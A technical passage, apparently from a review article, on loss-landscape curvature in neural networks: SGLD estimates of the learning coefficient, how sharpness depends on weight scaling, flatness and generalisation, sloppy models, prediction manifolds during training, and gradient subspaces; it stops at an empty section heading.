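A more sensitive test used displacements that shrink along steep directions and keep their full spread along low-curvature ones. At τr² = 10,000, the quartic correction to the estimated coefficient was 0.032% of the quadratic part. For the function x² + y⁴ with r = 0.025, the same calculation gives a correction nearly 40 times the quadratic part. So close to the trained weights, these components show little sign of a quartic rise along their low-curvature directions, although positive and negative quartic terms could cancel in the average.

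The quadratic part has a problem of its own, which is that it never settles on one value. For a quadratic loss with Hessian eigenvalues λᵢ, the sampling estimate works out as

½ Σᵢ τλᵢ / (τλᵢ + γ)

A direction adds about ½ to the estimate if its eigenvalue is well above γ/τ, and almost nothing if it is well below. Pythia-1B's spectrum has no gap where the estimate could level off. When Ji and colleagues raised τr² from 10,000 to a million (r² takes the place of 1/γ), the estimate grew about 16-fold.

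With the usual settings, SGLD also moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the samples were pulled toward the trained weights strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the estimates reflected almost nothing but that pull. Across training, the estimates from the usual settings followed B (partial rank correlation 0.50) but not the Fisher trace (−0.07). The information they add to the curvature therefore seems to come from the loss far from the trained weights.

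At the final checkpoint, the draws that stayed close still gave a ranking of the 144 components that correlated with the ranking by damage from removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16.

### Small eigenvalues and finite data

The true coefficient depends on which eigenvalues are exactly zero, which measurements of large networks cannot establish. In the earlier example, the Hessian has 10 eigenvalues of 100 and 10 million of 0.001. Its coefficient is 5,000,005, the same as if every eigenvalue were 100. With 50,000 examples, the formula for a quadratic loss gives an estimate of about 4.1 million at γ = 1 and 220,000 at γ = 100. If the small eigenvalues were exactly zero and the loss were flat along those directions, the coefficient would be 5.

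Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Both terms equal c⁴ at w = c. For tolerances far above c⁴, the quartic term dominates and the low-loss interval has length 2ε^¼, as if the exponent k were ¼. For tolerances far below c⁴, the length is 2ε^½/c and k takes its true value of ½. With c = 0.01, the change happens at a loss of about 10⁻⁸, which is far too small to matter in practice. They therefore propose measuring the exponent at a chosen tolerance, as the slope of log V against log ε, but how to choose the tolerance is an open question.

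Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, that exact redundancy is too narrow. They count the leading eigenvectors needed to recover a network's performance to within a tolerance. When small student networks learned to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, each extra hidden unit added 21 weights but raised this count by 10.8 until the student was as wide as the teacher, and by 1.7 after that. On MNIST, the count kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

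The theory's main guarantees also concern Bayesian learning with unlimited data. A Bayesian learner averages its predictions over all possible weights, giving more influence to those that fit the data better. This is infeasible for real networks. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason to expect practical training methods to share the Bayesian preference for degenerate minima, although it finds such a preference in stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) with small steps. For example, the arms of the cross-shaped valley of x²y² widen towards the centre, so random noise tends to carry the weights there. The result does not cover ReLU networks, because their losses are not analytic.

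A low coefficient also does not mean that the network has learned a simple function. Lau and colleagues describe a model with one weight w that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. With squared error, the coefficient is ½ if the target is f₁ and 1/16 if it is f₂, so the more complicated function has the flatter minimum. They consider the example contrived, since a real network's weights do more than blend two fixed functions.

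## Does flatness depend on how the weights are scaled, and does it predict generalisation?

The size of a Hessian eigenvalue depends on the scale of the weights. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 moves the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), and the network still computes f(x) = x. On the curve ab = 1, the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), so its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The rescaling therefore raises the larger eigenvalue from 2 to 100.01. Both settings give the same prediction for every input, so they do equally well on new data even though the second is about 50 times as sharp.

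### Making a minimum sharper at will

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, extended this argument to ReLU networks. They used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α. If H is the Hessian before the change, the Hessian afterwards is

H′ = DHD

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each weight in the first layer and α for each weight in the second. Entries of H for two first-layer weights are divided by α², and entries for two second-layer weights are multiplied by it. At a minimum, a non-zero Hessian has at least one positive diagonal entry, and an extreme enough α pushes that entry above any chosen number. The largest eigenvalue is at least as big as any diagonal entry, so it grows without limit, and so does the trace.

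In deeper networks, rescaling can enlarge many Hessian eigenvalues at once. Dinh and colleagues shrink every layer except the one with the fewest weights, and enlarge that one to compensate. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, this can raise at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen level. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Kühn and Rosenow has 410,880 weights, but only 1,280 in its last layer. If its Hessian had rank 100,000, rescaling could raise at least 98,720 eigenvalues above any chosen level.

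Two other definitions of flatness have similar problems. The first is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within a tolerance of its minimum value. Around the curve ab = 1, the strip where ab is within δ of 1 has width 2δ/a in the b direction. Its area is about 4.6δ between a = 1 and a = 10, and each further tenfold range of a adds the same amount, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. The second is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. For a distance of 0.1, the largest rise is about 0.01 at (1, 1) but about 0.5 at (0.1, 10).

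The argument has limits. Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp but cannot always make it flatter, because a² + b² is never below 2 on the curve. Dinh and colleagues also could not find a similar problem when the search for the largest rise in loss was restricted to a random subspace.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

Rescaling moves the weights to a different point. A change of coordinates keeps the same network but describes it with different numbers. Let M be the matrix of first derivatives of the old weights with respect to the new ones. At a point where the gradient is zero, the chain rule gives the new Hessian as

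H′ = MᵀHM

If Hv = 0 and M is invertible, then H′(M⁻¹v) = MᵀHv = 0. Each null direction v becomes the null direction M⁻¹v, so the number of zero eigenvalues stays the same. The numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues also stay the same, by Sylvester's law of inertia. A path of constant loss still has constant loss, although its length may change. The local learning coefficient is also unchanged if the change of coordinates and its inverse are both smooth.

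A linear change of coordinates M can alter the sizes of the non-zero eigenvalues. At a minimum of the loss, a suitable M turns every positive eigenvalue into 1, which removes the gap between outliers and bulk but leaves the exact zeros. Changing the units of the input has a similar but milder effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, a first-layer weight must be 255 times smaller to give the same output, and the loss's curvature with respect to that weight is 255² = 65,025 times as large.

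Both conditions on the formula matter. The function w² has curvature 2 at its minimum, but substituting w = η³ gives η⁶, which has zero curvature at its minimum because M is zero there. Where the gradient is not zero, changing coordinates adds a term to the Hessian. For example, the loss L = w has no curvature anywhere, but substituting w = e^η gives a second derivative of 1 at η = 0. Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, so even the number of zero eigenvalues can depend on the coordinates.

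Arjevani therefore calls the null space "intrinsic" and the spectrum "metric-dependent", where a metric is a rule for measuring lengths and angles among the weights. An eigenvalue is "near zero" only relative to a scale, such as how much the loss may rise when the weights move by 1% of their length.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show how to keep that scale fixed. If ordinary distance applies to the old weights, the same distances in the new coordinates come from the matrix MᵀM. Dividing this out of the new Hessian gives

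(MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀHM = M⁻¹HM

which has the same eigenvalues as H. This makes results consistent across coordinate systems, but it does not say which distance to choose in the first place. It also does not solve the problem of rescaling, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points, and ordinary distance gives them different eigenvalues.

### Adjusting sharpness for scale

One remedy is to multiply curvature by the size of the weights. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) does this for a single layer. If the layer has one output, the measure is the squared length of its weight vector times the trace of its part of the Hessian. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. For the weight b in the two-weight network, the measure is b² × a², which equals 1 everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

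The measure can still change when a single hidden unit is rescaled. One example is a network that computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, with all four weights equal to 1 and a single training input x = 1. For the layer containing b₁ and b₂, the measure is (b₁² + b₂²)(a₁² + a₂²) = 4. Changing a₁ to 10 and b₁ to 0.1 leaves the function the same but raises the measure to about 102. Multiplying each squared weight by its own curvature before summing would avoid this, since b₁²a₁² + b₂²a₂² is 2 in both cases.

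Another remedy, used in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), is to measure distance by the change in predictions, using the Fisher matrix. But a network with surplus weights has directions of zero length under the Fisher matrix, so the matrix is not a valid metric. Kristiadi and colleagues note that the usual fix is to add a small constant to the matrix, which brings back an arbitrary scale. Also, where the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix, dividing one by the other gives a curvature of exactly 1 in every direction outside the null space, so the result can't be used to tell sharp minima from flat ones.

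### Which scales does training reach?

Granziol objects that rescaling changes gradients too. The gradient of the two-weight loss is (1, 2) at (2, 1) but (0.1, 20) at (20, 0.1), even though the function is the same at both points. Gradients are still useful for training despite this. Granziol adds that practitioners do not rescale their networks during training, so sharpness might still be informative about the solutions they find.

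The two-weight network supports this. With very small steps, a changes at the rate −(ab − 1)b and b at the rate −(ab − 1)a, which keeps a² − b² constant. Training that starts at (0.5, 0.3) ends at about (1.04, 0.96), where the large eigenvalue is 2.006. Training could reach (10, 0.1) only if it started with a² − b² near 100. A large learning rate also prevents training from settling at sharp minima, because gradient descent is stable at a minimum only when the learning rate is below 2/λ_max. This limit is 1 at (1, 1) and about 0.02 at (10, 0.1).

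Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, restricts the choice further. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, point out that Dinh's argument fails when training includes weight decay, because rescaling changes the penalty but not the function. In the two-weight network, the penalty is 50 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1).

This reply is weaker when a study compares different training methods, because the methods can produce weights of different sizes. With batch normalisation, multiplying all the weights feeding a normalised layer by c leaves the function unchanged and divides the loss's curvature in those weights by c². Weight decay can therefore make a network look sharper just by shrinking its weights.

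### The case for flat minima

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks at flat minima generalise better to data outside the training set. They described a flat minimum as a large connected region where the error stays roughly constant. They reasoned that a network in such a region has a shorter description. If the loss hardly changes when a weight moves by 0.1, one decimal place is enough to record that weight, and a network that needs fewer digits is simpler and less likely to have memorised chance patterns in the data. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that they also thought a minimum should be equally flat for each weight.

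This argument does not support using the largest eigenvalue to measure flatness. At (a, b) = (1, 1), each weight needs two decimal places to keep ab within about 1% of its target. At (10, 0.1), a needs one decimal place and b needs three. Both points need four decimal places in total, although the largest eigenvalue is 50 times as large at the second point.

In an influential 2017 paper, Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea that flatter minima generalise better. In their experiments, large-batch training reached sharper minima than small-batch training and generalised slightly worse. However, batch size affects more than sharpness, so the result does not show that sharpness caused the difference in generalisation.

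Later theory suggests that the link between flatness and generalisation depends on the problem. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In some settings, they proved that the flattest solutions generalise. In others, some of the flattest solutions don't generalise, and algorithms that seek flatness also fail to. In a third group, some of the flattest solutions don't generalise but the algorithms still do, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

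### Sharper networks that do better

Granziol found several networks that were both sharper and more accurate than flatter ones. The clearest case is logistic regression on MNIST, whose loss has a single valley and which has no hidden layers to rescale. Raising the weight-decay coefficient from 0 to 0.0005 increased validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1% and the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8. This is probably because weight decay limits the model's confidence, and with cross-entropy, highly confident predictions shrink the Hessian.

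In the most striking case, Granziol trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Gadam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight and averages the weights over training. Both fitted more than 99.6% of the training images. Gadam did better on the held-out images, even though its largest eigenvalue was 30 to 40 times that of SGD. This is good evidence against judging networks by unadjusted sharpness. It is weaker evidence about flatness itself, because the network used batch normalisation and the two optimisers used different weight decay. If Gadam's weight vector were a sixth as long as SGD's, that alone could make the eigenvalue 36 times as large.

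Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used measures that do adjust for the scale of whole layers. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each training method from the same ten random starts. The methods included sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst nearby point instead of at the current weights, and augmentation, which randomly rotates and crops the training images. The Fisher–Rao norm in the table measures how strongly the loss responds when all the weights grow in proportion. Higher values in the last two columns mean sharper minima.

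| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were the sharpest by both measures, but remaining training error probably explains part of the difference. Both measures shrink as a network becomes confident about its training data, and the baseline networks fitted almost 100% of the training images, compared with about 98% for those trained with augmentation and SAM. The result also did not hold in every experiment. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm.

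Mason-Williams and colleagues avoided the difference in accuracy in a smaller experiment, where they trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Random labels increased sharpness much more. Sharpness can therefore reflect a tight boundary between classes, whether the task requires one or the network has memorised noise.

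### Evidence that flatness matters

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, make the strongest recent case that flatness matters for generalisation. They reduced flatness directly by adding a loss term that rewards high values of the relative flatness measure, on which higher values mean less flatness. A small ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 levelled off at about 60% validation accuracy, against about 78% at best. When they removed the term after 200 passes through the data, accuracy recovered and the measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the added term lowered accuracy from about 43% to 38%.

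This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the added term conflicts with the ordinary loss. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it works only while predictions are uncertain, whereas cross-entropy rewards confidence. The term may therefore have harmed learning in ways unrelated to flatness. They also used standard regularisation to help the network recover after removing the term. They report that encouraging flatness, as opposed to preventing it, does not improve generalisation much.

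Their own theorem assumes that all images of a class produce the same signals in the last hidden layer and that the classes are evenly spaced. Under these assumptions, the measure falls exponentially towards zero as the last layer's weights grow and the predictions become more confident, even if the predicted labels stay the same. A low value can therefore result from high confidence alone.

Shoham and colleagues suggest a different summary of the spectrum, the soft rank

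Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + c)

where c is the weight-decay coefficient. It has the same form as the sampling estimate of the local learning coefficient for a quadratic loss, and is roughly the number of eigenvalues above c. Weight decay thus supplies a scale for "near zero". Ten outliers can add at most 10, however large they are, so in a large network the total depends mostly on the bulk. Under several assumptions, including that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, Shoham and colleagues prove that with many examples the expected gap between test and training loss is close to the soft rank divided by the number of examples.

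They tested this on small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), computing each measure from the Fisher matrix on the training data. The soft rank had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with the gap, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. Some of the agreement may come from differences between datasets and training-set sizes, and the estimate becomes less reliable when a network is overconfident. Still, the comparison suggests that if curvature predicts generalisation, the number of eigenvalues above a suitable scale is more informative than the size of the outliers.

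### The same pattern in good and bad solutions

A bulk with a few outliers is much less informative than either of these numbers, because networks that generalise poorly have this pattern too. Sagun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images with batches of 10 and of 512, using the same learning rate and number of steps. Both solutions had a bulk near zero and the same number of outliers, though the outliers were larger with the large batches, which agrees with Keskar's result. The researchers also found many near-zero eigenvalues at random initial weights.

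This is partly because the rank bound on the Gauss-Newton matrix, one cause of the bulk, does not depend on whether the labels are correct. It guarantees as many zero eigenvalues for a network that has memorised random labels as for one trained on the true labels, although the first network would do no better than guessing on new images.

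## Is the space of predictions flat too?

Each setting of a network's weights produces a set of predictions. For N inputs and C classes, the predictions consist of N(C − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities for each input add up to 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, so each set of predictions is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The points the network can reach as its weights vary form a surface in this space.

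For a short step δ in the weights, the Fisher matrix F gives the squared distance that the predictions move, δᵀFδ. Most weight directions have tiny Fisher eigenvalues, so moving along them barely changes the predictions. This is the sense in which Karakida and colleagues described weight space as flat in most dimensions. Small Fisher eigenvalues do not establish that the surface of reachable predictions is also flat, whether "flat" means thin (extending only a short way in most directions) or uncurved.

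### Small eigenvalues without a thin or uncurved surface

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its predictions on two inputs are a and 0.001b. With squared error, one Fisher eigenvalue is a million times the other. If a and b can take any value, the reachable predictions fill the plane. If both weights must stay between −1 and 1, the predictions form a strip 2 units long and 0.002 wide. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases because they depend on derivatives at one point, not on the range of values the weights can take.

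If the predictions are instead cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change them, so one Fisher eigenvalue is zero everywhere. The reachable predictions still form a circle. Curvature depends on how the first derivatives change from point to point, and the Fisher matrix at one point contains only the first derivatives there.

Fisher eigenvalues, like Hessian eigenvalues, change with the units of the parameters. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, therefore measure the surface itself. From a starting point, they follow a geodesic (the equivalent of a straight line within the surface) in each direction until it reaches an edge. The length of a geodesic does not depend on how the model is parameterized.

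### Two exponentials with equal rates

Quinn and colleagues illustrate this geometry with a model that has two decay rates, θ₁ and θ₂:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

It could describe the total amount left of two decaying substances at time t. If both rates equal θ, the slope of y is −te^(−θt) along either rate. Raising one rate by s and lowering the other by s therefore changes nothing at first order. The full result is

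e^(−(θ+s)t) + e^(−(θ−s)t) ≈ 2e^(−θt) + s²t²e^(−θt)

With θ = 1 and s = 0.1, the prediction at t = 1 rises from 0.736 to 0.739. Raising both rates by 0.1 instead would lower it to 0.666. With s = 0.5, the prediction rises to 0.830, so a step five times as long has about 25 times the effect.

Summed over measurements at t = 1, 2 and 3, the Fisher matrix at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 has eigenvalues of about 0.46 and 0. The zero comes from an edge of the surface where the rates are equal, not from a flat region. The edge exists because swapping the rates leaves every prediction unchanged, so s and −s give the same point on the surface.

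The zero eigenvalue disappears if we describe the model by the average rate m and u = s². Increasing u slightly from zero then changes the predictions, to first order, by ut²e^(−mt). At the same point on the edge, the Fisher eigenvalues become about 1.49 and 0.063. The surface is therefore an ordinary two-dimensional sheet that ends there, and the zero eigenvalue was a result of the original coordinates.

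### Sloppy models and their ribbons

Researchers first noticed sloppy spectra in models of living cells. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) describes a model of how cells respond to growth signals, with 48 parameters and 68 data points. Its Hessian eigenvalues span a factor of more than a million. A step of fixed size along an eigenvector changes the model's behaviour in proportion to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the model is over 1,000 times as sensitive to some combinations of parameters as to others. A sum of 48 exponentials also has a sloppy spectrum, but a plane fitted to data does not.

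A sloppy model can make accurate predictions even when its parameters are very uncertain, because most of the uncertainty lies along directions that hardly affect the predictions. But these sloppy directions are not flat over long distances. Gutenkunst and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of one predicted protein activity in two ways, from the Hessian and by sampling parameters that fitted the data. The Hessian estimate was far too large because it leaves out the higher-order terms that limit how far the parameters can move in the sloppy directions.

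In many such models, the widths of the prediction surface form a roughly geometric series. Quinn and colleagues call this shape a hyperribbon, because a ribbon's length, width and thickness also differ greatly. In an eight-dimensional example in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (2009), the widths closely followed the square roots of the Fisher eigenvalues. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (2010) reports that the curvatures also form a geometric series, so a thin surface can still bend.

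The thinness can follow from smoothness alone. Suppose every prediction is a power series a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …, with all coefficients between −1 and 1 and times between −½ and ½. Dropping the terms from tᴺ onwards changes a prediction by at most

(½)ᴺ + (½)ᴺ⁺¹ + … = (½)ᴺ⁻¹

For N = 10 this bound is about 0.002. Even if the model had a thousand parameters, every prediction would lie within about 0.002 of a ten-dimensional space. *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models* (2018) extends this kind of bound to models that meet weaker smoothness conditions.

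Models that oscillate can have sloppy spectra without having thin prediction surfaces. *Unwinding the model manifold* (Francis and Transtrum, 2018) compared nine models that all had sloppy spectra. The three that do not oscillate had thin surfaces, while the three periodic and three chaotic models had strongly curved surfaces that tended to fill the space around them. The outputs of these six models stay within a fixed range but are extremely sensitive to some parameters, so a very long surface has to fold up inside a small region.

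The function cos(ωt) is a simple example with one parameter, ω. As ω grows, the function's values at t = 1 and t = √2 trace a curve that never closes and eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point of a square. Adding a hundred parameters with tiny effects of varying size would make the spectrum sloppy, but the surface of predictions would still fill the square.

### Many networks on one path

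The smoothness argument does not apply to large networks either, because they can fit even random labels. In their 2025 paper on sloppiness, Mao and colleagues therefore argue that the reachable predictions of a deep classifier span all N(C − 1) dimensions. Yet networks' predictions stay in a very thin part of this space during training.

The main evidence comes from Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, with six architectures of 0.3 to 43.9 million weights, several training methods and ten random starts. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 sets of predictions.

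To compare two sets of predictions, they added up √(p(c)q(c)) over the classes c for each image, where p and q are the two predicted probabilities, and averaged the negative logarithm of this sum over the images. This distance is zero when the predictions agree, and 0.11 between a 50/50 prediction and a 90/10 one. They then looked for a few coordinates that would reproduce the distances between all the sets, and did the same for 792 sets of predictions from networks trained on ImageNet.

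| Images | Dimensions of prediction space | Explained by 3 coordinates | Explained by 50 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training | 49.95 million | 84% | 96% |

These percentages are not the usual share of variance. If Λ stands for the eigenvalues of the centred distance matrix, the share explained is

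1 − √(sum of Λ² over the remaining coordinates / sum of Λ² over all)

Squaring gives small eigenvalues very little influence. If one eigenvalue is 10 and a hundred others are 0.1, the first coordinate accounts for only half of the sum, but the formula gives 90%. The predictions may therefore also vary slightly in many other directions.

Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimisation method. Weight decay and data augmentation had little effect. A large ResNet followed nearly the same path as a small one, but went further in the same number of steps. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path when trained on the true labels.

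This path is thin but not straight, and it differs clearly from the shortest route between equal probabilities for every class and the correct labels. The weights were not confined to a few dimensions in the same way. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of one configuration from different random starts, the variance explained by the top few dimensions of weight space fell in proportion to the number of starts. Networks can therefore make similar predictions throughout training with very different weights.

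Part of the similarity comes from shared endpoints. Networks with ordinary random weights start near equal probabilities, and those that train well end near the correct labels. Mao and colleagues built new coordinates from four points: the two endpoints and two averages of networks partway through training. After they excluded the networks far from the main path, these coordinates preserved the distances about as well as the first eight original ones. Mao and colleagues suggest that all the networks learn the same easy images early and the same hard ones late. These results are evidence about the predictions networks make during training, but much weaker evidence about the predictions that nearby weights could produce.

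### Why training paths are thin in linear models

The 2025 analysis works out when thin paths should appear in linear regression with more weights than examples. Let K be the matrix of dot products between the training inputs, divided by the number of examples, and let λᵢ be its eigenvalues. We can split the errors on the training examples into one component for each eigenvector of K. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies component i by

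1 − αλᵢ

so training needs about 1/(αλᵢ) steps to shrink it substantially.

Mao and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues fall geometrically, with λᵢ = e^(−(i−1)c). If c = 0.5 and α is just below 1, then 1,000 steps substantially reduce only the first 15 or so components. With c = 0.01 and enough examples, they would reduce about 690. Uneven inputs, which also cause small Hessian eigenvalues, therefore confine the learned changes in the predictions to a few directions.

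The number of dimensions the predictions occupy depends on the steepness of this decline, the number of training steps, and the size of the initial weights relative to the weights that generated the targets. Longer training reaches more components, and large random initial weights scatter the starting predictions over many dimensions. When the target weights are at least about nine times as large as the initial weights, fewer than three dimensions capture 95% of the variance under a broad range of conditions.

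In this model, the training predictions are linear in the weights, and because K has full rank, the weights can produce any set of training predictions. The surface of reachable predictions is therefore neither thin nor curved, although the paths are thin.

Mao and colleagues extend the analysis to small-batch training, weight decay and kernel methods, which apply a linear model to fixed features of the input. The analysis does not cover networks that learn their own features, but the predictions of linear networks trained on CIFAR-10 images occupied a region of prediction space similar to that of deep networks.

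Uneven inputs may not be necessary in deep networks. The 2023 paper also reports on networks trained on artificial inputs that varied equally in every direction. When training started near equal probabilities, ten coordinates explained 87% of the distances, as they did with uneven inputs. With ten very different starting points, the figure was 85%. The 2023 paper calls this "effectively low-dimensional", while the 2025 paper says that very distant starting points do not give a low-dimensional result, so the term has no fixed threshold.

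### Good performance with very different parameters

In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) studied how much a system's parameters can vary while it still performs well, using five systems ranging from the eye to an image classifier. In their model of the eye, 1,141 light receptors in a regular lattice captured only slightly more information than the same number scattered at random. In a model of three nerve cells that produce a feeding rhythm in crabs, the Hessian's eigenvalues spanned a factor of about 10 billion. Some combinations of the model's 20 parameters could therefore vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on the rhythm.

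They also calculate how much this variation lowers performance. Suppose the parameters vary at random around the optimum, with variance T/λᵢ along eigenvector i. To second order, each direction then lowers performance by ½λᵢ × T/λᵢ = T/2 on average, whatever its eigenvalue. With 100 directions and T = 0.0001, the total drop is 0.005. The standard deviation is 0.01 along a direction with eigenvalue 1 and 100 along one with eigenvalue 10⁻⁸. The figure of 100 depends on the second-order expansion holding over that whole distance, an assumption that fails badly in the cell model of Gutenkunst and colleagues.

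Bauer and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 classifier with about 270,000 weights to 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. Its Fisher matrix had about as many large eigenvalues as there were classes. In the tail, each tenfold range of sizes contained roughly the same number of eigenvalues. This tail developed during training. When they shuffled the labels, the network still reached 100% training accuracy, but the matrix had more moderate and large eigenvalues and fewer of the very smallest. The sloppy tail therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture. They estimated the matrix from 1,500 images, which allows at most 15,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so they could not determine how many of the other 255,000 are truly zero.

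### Predictions on new inputs

A direction that leaves the training predictions unchanged can change predictions elsewhere, even when every input feature varies in the training data. Suppose we fit w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² to two data points, at x = −1 and x = 1. Raising w₂ by s and lowering w₀ by s changes the prediction by s(x² − 1). The change is zero at both data points for any s, but −s at x = 0 and 8s at x = 3. The direction is in the null space of the Gauss-Newton matrix for the training data, but not in the null space of the matrix for a wider set of inputs.

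Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, give the general rule for a network's linear approximation. Moving the weights within the null space leaves every training prediction unchanged, but some of these moves change the prediction on a new input unless its output gradients are linear combinations of the training gradients. They estimate uncertainty by moving the weights randomly within the null space and measuring how much the predictions on a new input vary, and have applied this method to networks with up to 28 million weights. In the network itself, second-order effects can change the training predictions too, as they do in the model with two exponentials.

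Measurements of how much low-curvature directions affect new predictions seem to conflict. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, found a clear effect. They scored each input by taking the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, removing the part along the top few Hessian eigenvectors, and measuring the length of the rest. A high score means that moving the weights along low-curvature directions could change the prediction a lot. On each of four datasets, they trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks tended to disagree more on inputs with higher scores, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.87.

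They also trained networks to predict a noisy sine wave from inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. The networks disagreed most on inputs below −1 and above 2. With only two eigenvectors removed for one network, inputs outside the training ranges scored higher than inputs inside them in more than 90% of comparisons. Because so few directions were removed, the score may partly reflect the total length of the gradient rather than low curvature specifically.

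Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, concluded that moving a network's weights along low-curvature directions does not produce usefully different models. They trained a network with 2,181 weights to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. A random step of length 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the 500 lowest-curvature directions did not change the network's predicted label for any point. A step of length 0.1 within the three highest-curvature directions visibly moved the boundary between the classes.

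The two results are compatible. Labels can stay the same while probabilities change, and the 500 flattest directions are a much stricter selection than all the directions outside the top few. Madras and colleagues also tested inputs far from the training data, where the data constrain a network least. The spiral experiment is good evidence that moving far along some directions has little effect on labels, but it does not show that every low-curvature direction has little effect on predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

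Low-curvature directions can also matter more for some training inputs than for others, as the edit that stopped OLMo-2 7B from reciting memorised text showed. Merullo and colleagues compared directions of the signals entering one layer of that model. The half with the lowest estimated curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to ordinary text, while the tenth with the highest responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

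## Does training make progress in the outlier directions or in the bulk?

Low-curvature directions can affect a trained network's predictions, as the edit to OLMo-2 7B shows. This doesn't establish that training makes progress along them, and early evidence suggested that it hardly does. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) tracked the gradient in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on small random batches. The gradient soon lay almost entirely in the top subspace, whose dimension they set to the number of classes.

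In a fully connected network on MNIST and two networks on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional one and a ResNet-18, they found that the top ten eigenvectors' share of the gradient's squared length started small and quickly rose to nearly 1. For other networks they used a test that needs less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg, where H is the Hessian. This cosine is about 0.87 for a typical vector in the top subspace and close to zero for a random vector in the whole weight space. The measured values ranged from 0.86 for networks trained on random labels to 0.99 for a regression task. The top subspace also changed little after about the first 100 steps, while the next ten eigenvectors kept changing direction.

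A small step −sg, where s is the learning rate and g is the gradient, changes the loss by about −s|g|². If nearly all of |g|² is in the top subspace, a step using only that part of the gradient should lower the loss almost as much as the full step. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny subspace, but cautioned that repeated updates using only the top part might behave differently.

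### Testing the two subspaces separately

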